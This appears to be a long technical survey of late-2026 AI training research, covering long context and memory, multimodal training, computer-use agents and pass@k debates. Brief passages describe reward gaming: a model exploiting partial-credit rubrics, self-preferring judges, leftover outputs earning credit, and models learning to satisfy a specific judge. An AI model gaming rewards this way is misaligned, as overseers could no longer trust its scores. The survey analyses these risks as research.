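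*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. That 17-point difference is the best sign in these tests that benchmark results can miss differences in performance on real work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem when a model's judgments are used as rewards.

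Optimists can point to the same results. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's average rose by 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, which suggests that the barrier is not fixed. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at a contractor's level. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who had early access to the model, says he thinks it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still sees areas where it falls well behind people, but says that simple errors no longer explain those gaps.

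The optimists also have a good explanation for why such progress can be hard to notice. While a model meets 82% of a standard, someone has to check its work and fix the rest. Once it meets the whole standard, that person can hand the task over, so a small rise in quality can make the model much more useful. For the same reason, a rubric that gives partial credit can be a misleading reward, because a model can raise its score by perfecting the easy items and still leave the one fault that makes a person redo the work.

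Epoch's test is small and uses one organisation's standards. It shows that a gap existed in late 2026, but not whether the gap is closing because skills generalise or because developers are adding more kinds of work to training. If developers have bought environments for designing charts and analysing data centres, better scores on those tasks would also be expected under Millidge's pessimistic scenario. Outsiders can't check whether they have, because the companies don't publish lists of the tasks they train their models on.

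## Long context and memory

An agent that spends a day on a coding project produces more text than most models can take in at once. Its reasoning may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and every command adds output. This limit, called the context window, affects training as well as use, because an attempt that exceeds it counts as a failure even if the work was good. Developers have responded by lengthening the window and by training models to work within a short one.

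### Lengthening the window

A transformer's attention layers compare each token with earlier ones to determine which information to use. The comparison alone doesn't account for word order, so the model also needs a position encoding. Many models rotate the numbers that represent a token by an angle that grows with its position, which makes the comparison depend on how far apart two tokens are. A model trained on sequences of up to 8,000 tokens has had no training on the angles for a distance of 30,000, and it handles them badly. One remedy is to divide every position by a constant. Dividing by four fits 32,000 positions into the range used in training, but it also makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart.

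Developers then train the model further on long documents. They usually keep this phase short because long inputs take a lot of compute. Cursor did most of Composer 2's mid-training on sequences of 32,000 tokens and finished with a shorter phase at 256,000, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

Long contexts take a lot of computation because of attention. A model with 32 billion parameters might have 64 layers, each comparing vectors of 5,120 numbers. For each pair of tokens, a layer performs about 4 × 5,120 operations, half to compare the two and half to pass information between them. Over 64 layers, that is about 1.3 million operations per pair. The parameters add 64 billion operations per token, regardless of context length.

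| Length of text (tokens) | Pairs of tokens | Operations from parameters | Operations from attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 32 million | 0.5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.04 × 10¹⁵ |
| 128,000 | 8.2 billion | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ | 10.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 64 × 10¹⁵ | 655 × 10¹⁵ |

Sixteen times as much text contains 256 times as many pairs of tokens. If each token could attend only to the previous 4,000, reading a million tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ attention operations instead of 655 × 10¹⁵, but the model could not directly access anything older. Other designs compress the past into a state of fixed size. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *MemAgent* that attention methods that use less compute typically require training a model from scratch.

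### Accepted length and usable length

A model may accept a long input without using it well. Yu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which has a million-token context window, on questions whose answers were scattered among irrelevant articles. It answered 62% correctly when the input was 7,000 tokens long, 52% at 112,000 tokens and none at 896,000.

The usable length also depends on the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested GPT-5, which had a context window of 272,000 tokens. It was good at finding one phrase in a long text. On OOLONG, where the answer depends on nearly every line, it scored 44% at 131,000 tokens. On a version that requires comparing nearly every pair of lines, it scored 0.1 out of 100 at only 32,000 tokens, although the very long answers may account for some of that failure. Newer flagship models probably do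 better than these 2025 models.

One likely cause of failures on long inputs is that attention gets diluted. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) gives this explanation and finds that writing more reasoning soon stops helping. Each time a token attends to earlier tokens, the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the relevant token has a score of 8 and every irrelevant one has a score of 0. The relevant token's weight is e⁸/(e⁸ + n), where n is the number of irrelevant tokens, so it falls from 75% when n is 1,000 to 3% when n is 100,000.

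### Summaries the model learns to write

Many agents handle a full context window by compaction, which replaces the early part of the attempt with a summary, so their later steps depend on what the summary kept. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, had the same model do the coding on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

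Cursor trained a model to write its own summaries, as *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes, and Cassano and Rush explain the procedure in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. When the context reaches a set length, the system prompts the model to summarise it. The model reasons about what to keep, writes the summary, and continues from it with its plan and list of remaining tasks. One attempt may include several summaries, and the final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including those in the summaries. If a summary written during the calendar repair leaves out that an earlier edit broke ordinary February dates, the model may repeat the edit and fail, and training then makes that kind of summary less likely.

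Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 from a carefully tuned prompt. On CursorBench, Composer's summaries also halved the performance loss from compaction. In one test, an early version worked for 170 turns to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor. It condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000, keeping details such as the simulator's non-standard system call numbers and the fact that no image had appeared yet.

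Li and colleagues used PPO to credit individual summaries more precisely, because it includes a network that can predict the eventual reward after each one. They also gave early summaries less credit the more the model wrote afterwards. Without this reduction, each stretch of work would receive the final reward as though the task had ended there.

Without training on summaries, GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.8% of the SWE-bench tasks and 21.3% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training it to work from summaries, but not to write them, raised the scores to 64.5% and 21.7%. Training both skills raised them to 66.4% and 26.2%. Reinforcement learning without compaction can make a model worse at it. A smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, solved 50.5% with compaction before such training and 48.2% afterward. Li and colleagues' method has since become part of the training for GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

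*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) judges summaries more directly. It keeps the reward for finishing the task and adds one for summaries that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. For every token the model writes after a compaction, it calculates the probability given the summary and the probability given the full history. The more the two probabilities differ, the lower the summary's reward. It also uses on-policy distillation on these later tokens, with the same model, given the full history, as the teacher.

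Suppose the summary doesn't mention that the model has already read a file. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to opening it again, but would have given 0.05 with the full history. The signal for opening it is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training discourages the model from reopening the file.

With a 32,000-token window, Qwen3.5-4B trained on the task reward alone scored 58.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, and the method raised this to 62.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 46.8% to 51.1%. Rewarding only the summaries lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score to 56.7%, so both signals were necessary.

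Studies differ on whether summaries can replace a longer window. Jiang and colleagues got 63.8% and 55.5% from the same model when they trained it with a 128,000-token window and no summaries. Li and colleagues' model scored 66.4% on SWE-bench, compared with 64.0% for one trained with a 160,000-token window, but it could work through four stretches of 80,000 tokens, twice as many tokens in total. Jiang and colleagues' comparison is fairer because both versions had about 128,000 tokens in total, and it suggests that summaries still lose something useful in software repair.

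### Memory rewritten passage by passage

MemAgent applies a similar idea to documents that are too long to read at once. The model receives the question, a passage of 5,000 tokens and a memory of about 1,000 tokens. It writes a new memory that replaces the old one, then moves to the next passage. After the last passage, it answers from the memory alone. A window of about 8,000 tokens is enough for a document of any length, and the computation grows linearly with its length.

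The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. Yu and colleagues subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and apply the result to every memory update in that attempt. Over many attempts, this favours updates that keep the necessary details.

Training used documents of about 60,000 tokens, which take about a dozen updates each. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 81% on documents of 7,000 tokens and 72% on documents of 3.5 million, which take about 700 updates. Even if lost facts caused the whole decline, the model would lose a necessary fact only about once in several thousand updates. Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure did much worse as documents grew longer.

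The test resembled the training questions, though the method also raised the average on a more varied set from 34.7% to 48.2%. A greater limitation is that the model has the question while it reads, so it can safely discard anything irrelevant to it. An assistant that takes notes for future use has to choose what to keep before its user asks a question.

Giving every update the same credit also obscures which ones helped. Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, have a fixed model answer questions about the current passage and each later one, using the memory from before the rewrite and then the memory from after it:

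gain = Σ (score with new memory − score with old memory)

Suppose three passages remain. The old memory would score 0.6 on each, and the new one scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The total rises from 1.8 to 2.1, a gain of 0.3. Training credits the rewrite with this gain and the gains from later rewrites. A detail that is useless now can therefore earn credit if it helps with a much later passage.

On scientific papers, this training shortened the average memory from 202 tokens to 43 and raised the score for extracting relationships between methods, tasks and datasets from 15.5 to 26.5. MemAgent scored 24.9 with the same model answering, so the advantage over it was much smaller. Training on the final score alone did not consistently beat having no memory. The method also needs correct answers for the individual passages, which are rarely available in ordinary work.

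Two projects from October 2026 train models to maintain a lasting store of notes. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) rewards a model for recording the evidence in each passage and for notes that contribute to correct answers, and penalises it for letting the store grow. *Uni-Mem* (2026) trains a model to search its store before writing, so it can find notes that a new passage duplicates or contradicts.

### Models that call themselves

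Zhang and colleagues keep the whole input outside the model's context window. Their system stores it as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to search or divide the text, and that code can call a language model on any piece. The system adds only a short excerpt of the printed output to the context. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the window.

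Suppose the input contains 5,000 customer questions and the task is to count those about refunds. The model can write code that sends the questions to another model in batches of 50 for labelling, stores the labels, and counts the refund labels, so no single call has to process the whole input.

The table shows scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls.

| Method | Research questions over 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG with pairs (32,000 tokens) |
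|---|---|---|---|
| Put the input in the window | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarise repeatedly | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Python session, no calls to a model | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Python session, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Python session, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For research questions, keeping the documents outside the context window brought nearly all the benefit, and an ordinary coding agent did slightly better than the recursive method. Calls to a model helped when the task depended on every line. The comparison is probably unfair to summaries, because Zhang and colleagues wrote them with the very small GPT-5-nano. Recursion can also be expensive. An OOLONG task cost $0.43 on average with one level of calls and $0.14 without the method. With Qwen3-Coder, adding a second level lowered the OOLONG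 score from 48% to 26%, because the model often made syntax errors and the extra level multiplied them.

Those results came from prompting, but training helps too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 attempts by a much larger Qwen model, after correcting common mistakes in the code. This improved its scores by a median of 28% in relative terms. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) teaches the pattern of delegation using 2,479 dialogues whose subtasks and answers are fake.

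In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find repeated passages in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The model also improved on harder versions of the task with up to a million tokens. The reward depended on the final answer. Because the method never deletes the input, the reward is credited to the code that chose which parts to read and how to divide them.

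*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) gives each call its own reward when calls make further calls, and compares that reward with the average result of other complete attempts. However, the model invents most subtasks as it works, so they have no answer key. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains the model to write a rubric for each subtask and grade the result. On two sets of text-based tasks, this beat earlier recursive agents by an average of 5.4 points on one set and 13.1 on the other. It may work less well on open-ended tasks, where models tend to overrate their own output.

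### Updating the parameters while reading

Test-time training stores information in the model's parameters, whereas the methods so far keep it as text. The model reads a passage, adjusts some of its parameters to lower its loss on that passage, and continues. This needs no reward or answer key, because the text provides the training signal.

The drawback is that a detail can matter for a later question without helping much to predict the passage around it. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) partly addresses this by using an earlier stage of training to choose starting parameters that predict later text well after the updates. In models with 3 billion parameters, the benefit from longer context grew as it does with full attention, and the method was 2.7 times faster than full attention at 128,000 tokens.

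Recalling an exact detail is a harder test. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (August 2026) reports over 90% accuracy at finding a hidden passkey in texts eight times as long as those used in training. Its largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* instead adapts existing models by updating only the attention weights that produce each token's query. This counteracts dilution, and in the study it was a better use of computation than generating more reasoning. It is still unclear how well these methods would work in the largest models.

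### Longer tasks and lasting learning

Training with summaries and memories changes a model permanently, but it mainly teaches the model how to keep information. The information itself is lost after the task unless the system saves it. For example, a model that Tang and colleagues trained on scientific papers also wrote slightly better notes on website privacy policies. The content of the papers was no use for that task, so the improvement came from a general skill.

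Researchers disagree about whether saved notes are enough for continual learning, in which an agent learns from experience. Notes are practical because an agent can look up what it wrote months ago, and people can read, correct or delete the entries. *MemQ* (2026) offers some evidence that notes can also improve performance. Its system gives an old note some of the credit when that note helps the agent write a new one that later proves useful. Across eight benchmarks, agents improved both as they worked and on tasks held out for testing, though the gains on multiple-choice reasoning were smaller.

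The main objection to relying on notes for memory is that many skills are hard to write down. An experienced programmer doesn't consult notes before every decision. An agent that relies on them has to find the right ones, fit them into its context window and use them well, and models still struggle with long inputs. Changing the model's parameters avoids this problem, but it requires a reliable training signal and can damage other skills.

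Cursor has come close to continual learning in a product by retraining Composer on user feedback, which usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. It changed the reward after monitoring revealed an unwanted shift in the model's behaviour. The feedback teaches a shared model what users tend to want, but not how a particular company works, which an employee would also learn. Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to individual organisations. It also expects feedback to become less frequent as tasks get longer, but each response to cover a complete piece of work.

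Test-time training could in principle let each agent learn separately, but so far it has worked mostly on single long texts. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to follow an agent through months of varied work and check whether it improved at tasks it had not seen before.

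## Training on images, video and screens

Some tasks depend on things that are hard to put into words, such as the shape of a chart or the position of a button on a screen. To train models on these tasks, developers convert pictures into tokens that a model can process alongside text. Pictures fill the context window quickly, so video in particular has the same problems as other long inputs.

### How a picture becomes tokens

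The system first cuts an image into small squares called patches. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) used images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, so each image had 256 patches. Each patch consists of 588 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. A small layer turns these numbers into a vector as long as the one that represents a word, and the transformer then handles both in the same way.

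An image patch doesn't come from a fixed vocabulary, so the model can't assign a probability to every possible next patch. Developers therefore often calculate the loss on the text alone and use the picture as context. If a caption reads "a dog on a red sofa", the picture makes "red" easier to predict. Training on the picture itself requires a different loss. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) add noise to images and train the model to remove it, which also teaches it to generate pictures.

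A video is a series of such pictures. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, an hour takes about 920,000 tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on the open model that Cursor used for Composer 2, describes averaging each group of four frames, which would cut the total to 230,000. Kuaishou's Keye-VL-2.0 encodes each sampled frame separately and puts a written timestamp before it, which helps the model identify when something happened. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report*, a small scoring network then selects the 2,048 earlier tokens most relevant to each new one, whereas full attention would cover 125 times as many at the end of a 256,000-token window.

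### Attached and native vision

Developers usually add vision by connecting an image encoder to a finished language model. Kuaishou connected an encoder that had learned to match pictures with captions to a Qwen3 reasoning model, through a small network called a projector. It trained only the projector at first, so that the new input wouldn't disrupt what the language model had already learned. It then trained all the parameters on about 3 trillion tokens of captions, illustrated web pages, video, ordinary text and examples of specific skills such as counting objects.

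Native training includes pictures from the start, though developers use the term loosely. The Kimi team calls K2.5 native, but started with a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, then continued training it on about 15 trillion tokens of text and pictures.

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch, most with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters. Some passed image patches directly to the main transformer, an approach called early fusion. Others used late fusion, in which a separate encoder processes the patches first. Loss scaled as compute to the power −0.0492 with early fusion and −0.0494 with late fusion, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11% either way. Early fusion trained faster, used less memory and did slightly better in small models. The fitted law also predicted the loss of a larger, 8-billion-parameter model to within about 0.6%.

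The case for starting from scratch is weaker. The researchers also added pictures to a language model that had trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. Models trained from scratch caught up with it on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but they might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and illustrated documents. The researchers suggest that training from scratch could still take less compute overall, because training the language model also took compute. A developer that already has a good language model doesn't need to repeat that training, so attaching vision still makes sense.

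The Kimi team tested when to introduce pictures, keeping the total amounts of text and visual data fixed.

| When visual data begins | Visual share from then on | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway through | 20% | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

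Spreading the pictures thinly over the whole run worked best on nearly every measure, including most of the text scores.

Vision also seems to need more data than language for a model of a given size. Tong and colleagues estimate that the best way to use ten times the compute is to train on 3.4 times as much text and 4.3 times as much visual data. They project that the ideal ratio of visual data to text would be 51 times higher for a model with a trillion parameters than for one with a billion. In mixture-of-experts models, the multiples for ten times the compute were closer, at 3.9 for text and 4.4 for visual data.

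That projection extends far beyond the models they trained, and the exponents vary between studies. For text in mixture-of-experts models, their fit makes the best model 2.6 times as large when compute increases tenfold. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives about 4.5 times.

### Pictures when text runs short

Developers hope that pictures and video can keep models improving after they have used most of the good text. So far, photographs and video have done little to improve models' performance on text. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus about as many tokens of video. The second model predicted ordinary web text slightly better but did slightly worse on a less familiar collection of notes.

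Replacing the video with captioned images made text prediction worse. The researchers attribute this to the captions rather than the images, because captions that differed more from ordinary web text worsened prediction more.

Adding pictures also takes compute. Wu and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens from illustrated documents and captioned images. With the amount of text held fixed, adding this data left average scores on 16 text benchmarks about the same. But reaching a given loss on text took about 5% more total compute when the extra data equalled 10% of the text, and 17% more when it equalled 30%. A developer with plenty of text and no interest in pictures would do better to use that compute on text.

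Document pages are more promising. Converting a scientific paper to plain text can lose its diagrams and scramble its equations and tables. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained existing models on the same collection of scientific PDFs in two forms, alongside 100 billion tokens of other text. In one version, software extracted about 80 billion tokens of text from the PDFs. In the other, a fixed encoder turned the pages into about 20 billion visual tokens, leaving out blank areas, and the model learned to pick out the next patch's features from among those of other patches. The researchers then fine-tuned the models from both versions in the same way and tested them on text alone.

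| Model | Extra training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | None | 82.3 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | Extracted text | 83.9 | 76.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | Page images | 85.1 | 79.3 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 59.5 | 39.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | Extracted text | 60.6 | 43.9 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | Page images | 62.8 | 47.1 | 24.3 |

Page images also did better with the two other models the researchers tried. Some of the differences are small, but all of them favor the images, which used a quarter as many tokens. This shows that models can learn more from documents developers already have. Both versions still trained on a large amount of text, so the results don't show that images can replace it altogether. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on photographs or video.

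The evidence that text data improves a model's vision is clearer than the evidence that visual data improves its language. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Image generation and every measure of visual understanding improved. Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images, plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images, answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

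### Better reasoning in text

Pictures might teach a model something about space that it can use in text tasks, even if they don't lower its loss on text. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of models trained on identical text. One model in each pair also received pictures, while the other received a blank token in place of each image patch. At the same compute, their losses on plain text never differed by more than about 0.13%.

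In the largest pair, the model trained on pictures scored 44.3% on spatial questions asked entirely in words, and the model trained without them scored 39.9%. One of the tests was Blocksworld, in which the model lists the moves that rearrange blocks into a given arrangement. The model trained on pictures solved 27.6% of these problems and the other model solved 21.0%. Training on pictures helped most consistently on tasks like this one, which require tracking positions as they change.

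The size of the benefit is uncertain. It was only about 1.2 points in the next two sizes down, and one of the smaller pairs showed none. Making the model larger helped much more. Without pictures, the score rose from 15.1% in the smallest model to 39.9% in the largest. The largest used only about 3 billion parameters per token, so a much bigger model might learn the same spatial skills from text alone.

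Reinforcement learning on pictures could also help with text. The Kimi team trained K2.5 to count and locate objects, read charts and documents, and solve science problems that require a picture, with rewards based on the outcome. After this training, its score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA Diamond, and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, a test of long documents. The team thinks that practice at extracting information from pictures made the model more reliable on similar questions in text.

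The gain on GPQA Diamond is only about four questions. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance. But comparing one model before and after training can't show that the pictures caused the gains, because the same amount of reinforcement learning on text might have helped as much or more.

Kuaishou's warning about forgotten reasoning skills covers video understanding as well as agent tasks, which suggests that visual training can also do harm. Its results may differ because it added vision to a model that already reasoned well and so had more reasoning skill to lose. There is fairly good evidence that training on images improves spatial reasoning, at least in small models, but a wider benefit to reasoning remains unproven.

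### Using a computer by sight

The clearest benefit of visual training is that it lets a model attempt tasks that a text-only model can't. Many programs have no interface for other software, so an agent has to operate them through the screen, as a person would.

Suppose a user asks an agent to set up an automatic reply for 21 to 25 December in an office mail program. The program runs on a virtual machine, and each turn begins with a screenshot. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, split into patches of 32 by 32, takes 2,040 tokens.

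The model finds the settings icon and writes a command such as `click(1843, 52)`. The surrounding software performs the click and returns a new screenshot with the settings open. The model opens the page for automatic replies, clicks on the start date and types "21 December". If the click lands too low, the date may end up in the message box. The next screenshot shows the mistake, so the model can delete the text and try again. Once it has entered both dates and saved the settings, it ends the task.

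A program then checks the mail server's records. The reward is 1 if the reply is on, both dates are correct and no other setting has changed, and 0 otherwise. A "Saved" message on the screen is not enough to get the reward.

A recorded demonstration of a click contains one exact position, so fine-tuning on it penalises the model for writing the coordinate 1850 instead of 1843, even if both positions fall on the settings icon. Reinforcement learning can give both clicks the same reward, because both open the settings.

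Screenshots fill the context window quickly in long tasks. Fifty of them take 102,000 tokens, while the model might write only 2,500 tokens of commands and reasoning. Training can exclude the screenshots from the update, as *Search-R1* does with retrieved passages.

Developers now prepare models for this work early. Kuaishou includes graphical interfaces in pretraining, and companies buy copies of websites for agents to practise on. Leading models achieved strong results on office work in late 2026, but those results are only indirect evidence of skill with graphical interfaces. An agent can analyse data or write a report using files and commands, so a model that does such work well may still be slow or unreliable in an unfamiliar program.

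### Looking again at part of an image

Models often shrink large images, which can make small details unreadable. Wu and colleagues limited each image to 1,536 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A photograph of 4,096 by 3,072 pixels would need 12,288 patches, eight times the limit, so each side would have to shrink by a factor of 2.8. Lettering 14 pixels high would shrink to 5 pixels. The model can read the lettering at full resolution if it crops that part from the original, as long as the crop covers no more than an eighth of the image.

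Reasoning models can manipulate an image partway through a trace by writing code that crops, rotates or enlarges it. The result comes back as new visual tokens. They can also draw on the image, for example to mark objects they have already counted or add a line to a geometry diagram. To estimate an object's size, K2.5 can turn the picture black and white and count the pixels. The Kimi team reports that its approach carried over to locating objects, counting them and reading text.

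To teach this behaviour, the team fine-tuned K2.5 on text examples only, with image operations written as Python code, and then used reinforcement learning on visual tasks. Adding visual examples to the fine-tuning gave much worse results, possibly because there were too few good ones. The text examples alone were not enough, because the model sometimes ignored the image until reinforcement learning required it to look at the image to earn the reward.

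Models can also develop a habit of cropping unnecessarily, as they can with other tool calls. AdaTooler-V, an earlier system cited in *Video-Coder* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), adjusts rewards so that a model uses visual tools only when they measurably help.

### Scoring the rendered picture

When a model writes code for a web page, a chart or an animation, a test can confirm that the code runs but not that the result looks right. Developers can have another model score the picture the code produces.

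Video-Coder applies this to video. Ordinary video generators often get the number of objects wrong or make them move in impossible ways. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a script for Blender, a 3D graphics program. If a user asks for three balls falling from different heights, the script creates exactly three balls and sets their paths. Blender renders the scene as a plain grey draft, and a separate video generator, MiniMax-H3, adds realistic surfaces and lighting while following the draft's layout and motion.

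The model can revise its script over many turns. After each run, it receives any error messages, warnings about problems such as an empty frame, and a few frames of the draft. When it submits the script, the system runs it again in a clean folder, so a video left over from an earlier attempt can't earn credit.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash and then used GRPO with this reward:

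R = 0.5 × video score + e^(−s/T) × execution score

Here s is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The execution score is 1 if the tool calls are valid and the script passes every check, and 0 otherwise. Another model gives the video score, between 0 and 1, by comparing the finished video with the request and with a reference video. The weight on execution falls from 1 to 0.37 during training.

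Suppose two of eight scripts fail and score 0 on both parts. The other six run, and three of their videos score 0.6 and three score 0.8. At the start of training, GRPO gives the better videos an advantage only 0.17 higher than the others, because most of the variation in the group's scores comes from the gap between working and broken scripts. By the end, their advantage is 0.32 higher. When all eight scripts run, they get the same execution score, so only video quality affects their advantages.

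PhyGenBench, which tests whether videos obey physical laws, gives some idea of what each part contributes:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 alone | 0.61 |
| With the fine-tuned model's drafts | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning, video score only | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning, execution score only | 0.64 |
| Both scores, fixed weights | 0.65 |
| Both scores, falling weight on execution | 0.67 |

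The differences between neighbouring rows are small, so their order could be partly due to chance. The overall gain is more convincing because it also appears on the physics tests of a second benchmark, VBench-2.0, where the average rose from 54.6% to 78.2%. Different models judged PhyGenBench and supplied the training reward, so it is less likely that the agent merely learned one judge's preferences. The agent raised the PhyGenBench score by only 0.03 when used with a video generator it hadn't trained with.

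This reward takes far more compute than checking an answer, because every finished attempt needs a new video. The researchers used 16 processors to generate videos and 8 to train the model. The reference videos are also a limitation because MiniMax-H3 made them from Gemini's drafts. An agent that staged a scene better than Gemini did could therefore receive a lower reward for departing from Gemini's version.

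## New abilities or more reliable old ones

Reinforcement learning has raised scores in mathematics, software repair, web search and the use of images. A higher score can mean that a model now solves problems it could not solve before, or only that it more often solves problems it could already solve in some attempts. The difference affects how developers use their compute, because if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, the base model limits which problems it can solve, and extending that limit takes better pretraining.

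### How the curves cross

Researchers try to distinguish new abilities from more reliable old ones by comparing pass@1 with pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, for a large k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If training produces a model that solves 70% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest, pass@1 rises to 63% while pass@64 falls to about 70%.

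| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 19% | 56% | 71% | 96% |
| Trained model | 63% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The trained model is more than twelve times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model solves more of the test when each model has 24 or more attempts. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs one answer, but someone with a reliable checker could run the base model 64 times and keep any answer that passes.

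In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in many open models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models improved faster with more attempts and eventually overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained the correct lines of reasoning, and that reinforcement learning makes those lines more likely but loses some others.

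More recent measurements look similar. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO and gave them up to 512 attempts at each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| 4 billion, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
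| 8 billion, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| 8 billion, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

The trained models stay ahead well past 100 attempts, but their lead is gone by 256. The larger one ends up behind by less than two problems, so it is fairer to call the result a tie than to say that training made the model worse.

No finite number of attempts can prove that a model never solves a problem. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, 64 attempts will all fail 94% of the time, and even 1,024 attempts will all fail 36% of the time. With unlimited attempts, almost any model would eventually succeed, because it assigns a tiny probability to nearly every string of text. The dispute over whether training adds new abilities or makes old ones more reliable therefore only makes sense for a stated number of attempts.

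### Lucky answers

The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random from this range would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Some of a base model's successes that come only after many tries could therefore be guesses, or the result of faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with the version the DAPO team had trained from it. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Wen and colleagues then had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model check the reasoning several times. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. On this measure,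 the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended. On the easier MATH-500, the base model could still reach sound solutions given enough attempts.

The result depends heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues inspected some of its rejections by hand and agreed with them, but they couldn't check them all. A small reasoning model may reject a base model's terse solutions more readily than long traces that resemble its own. The researchers also acknowledge that training may instead have taught the model to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no error.

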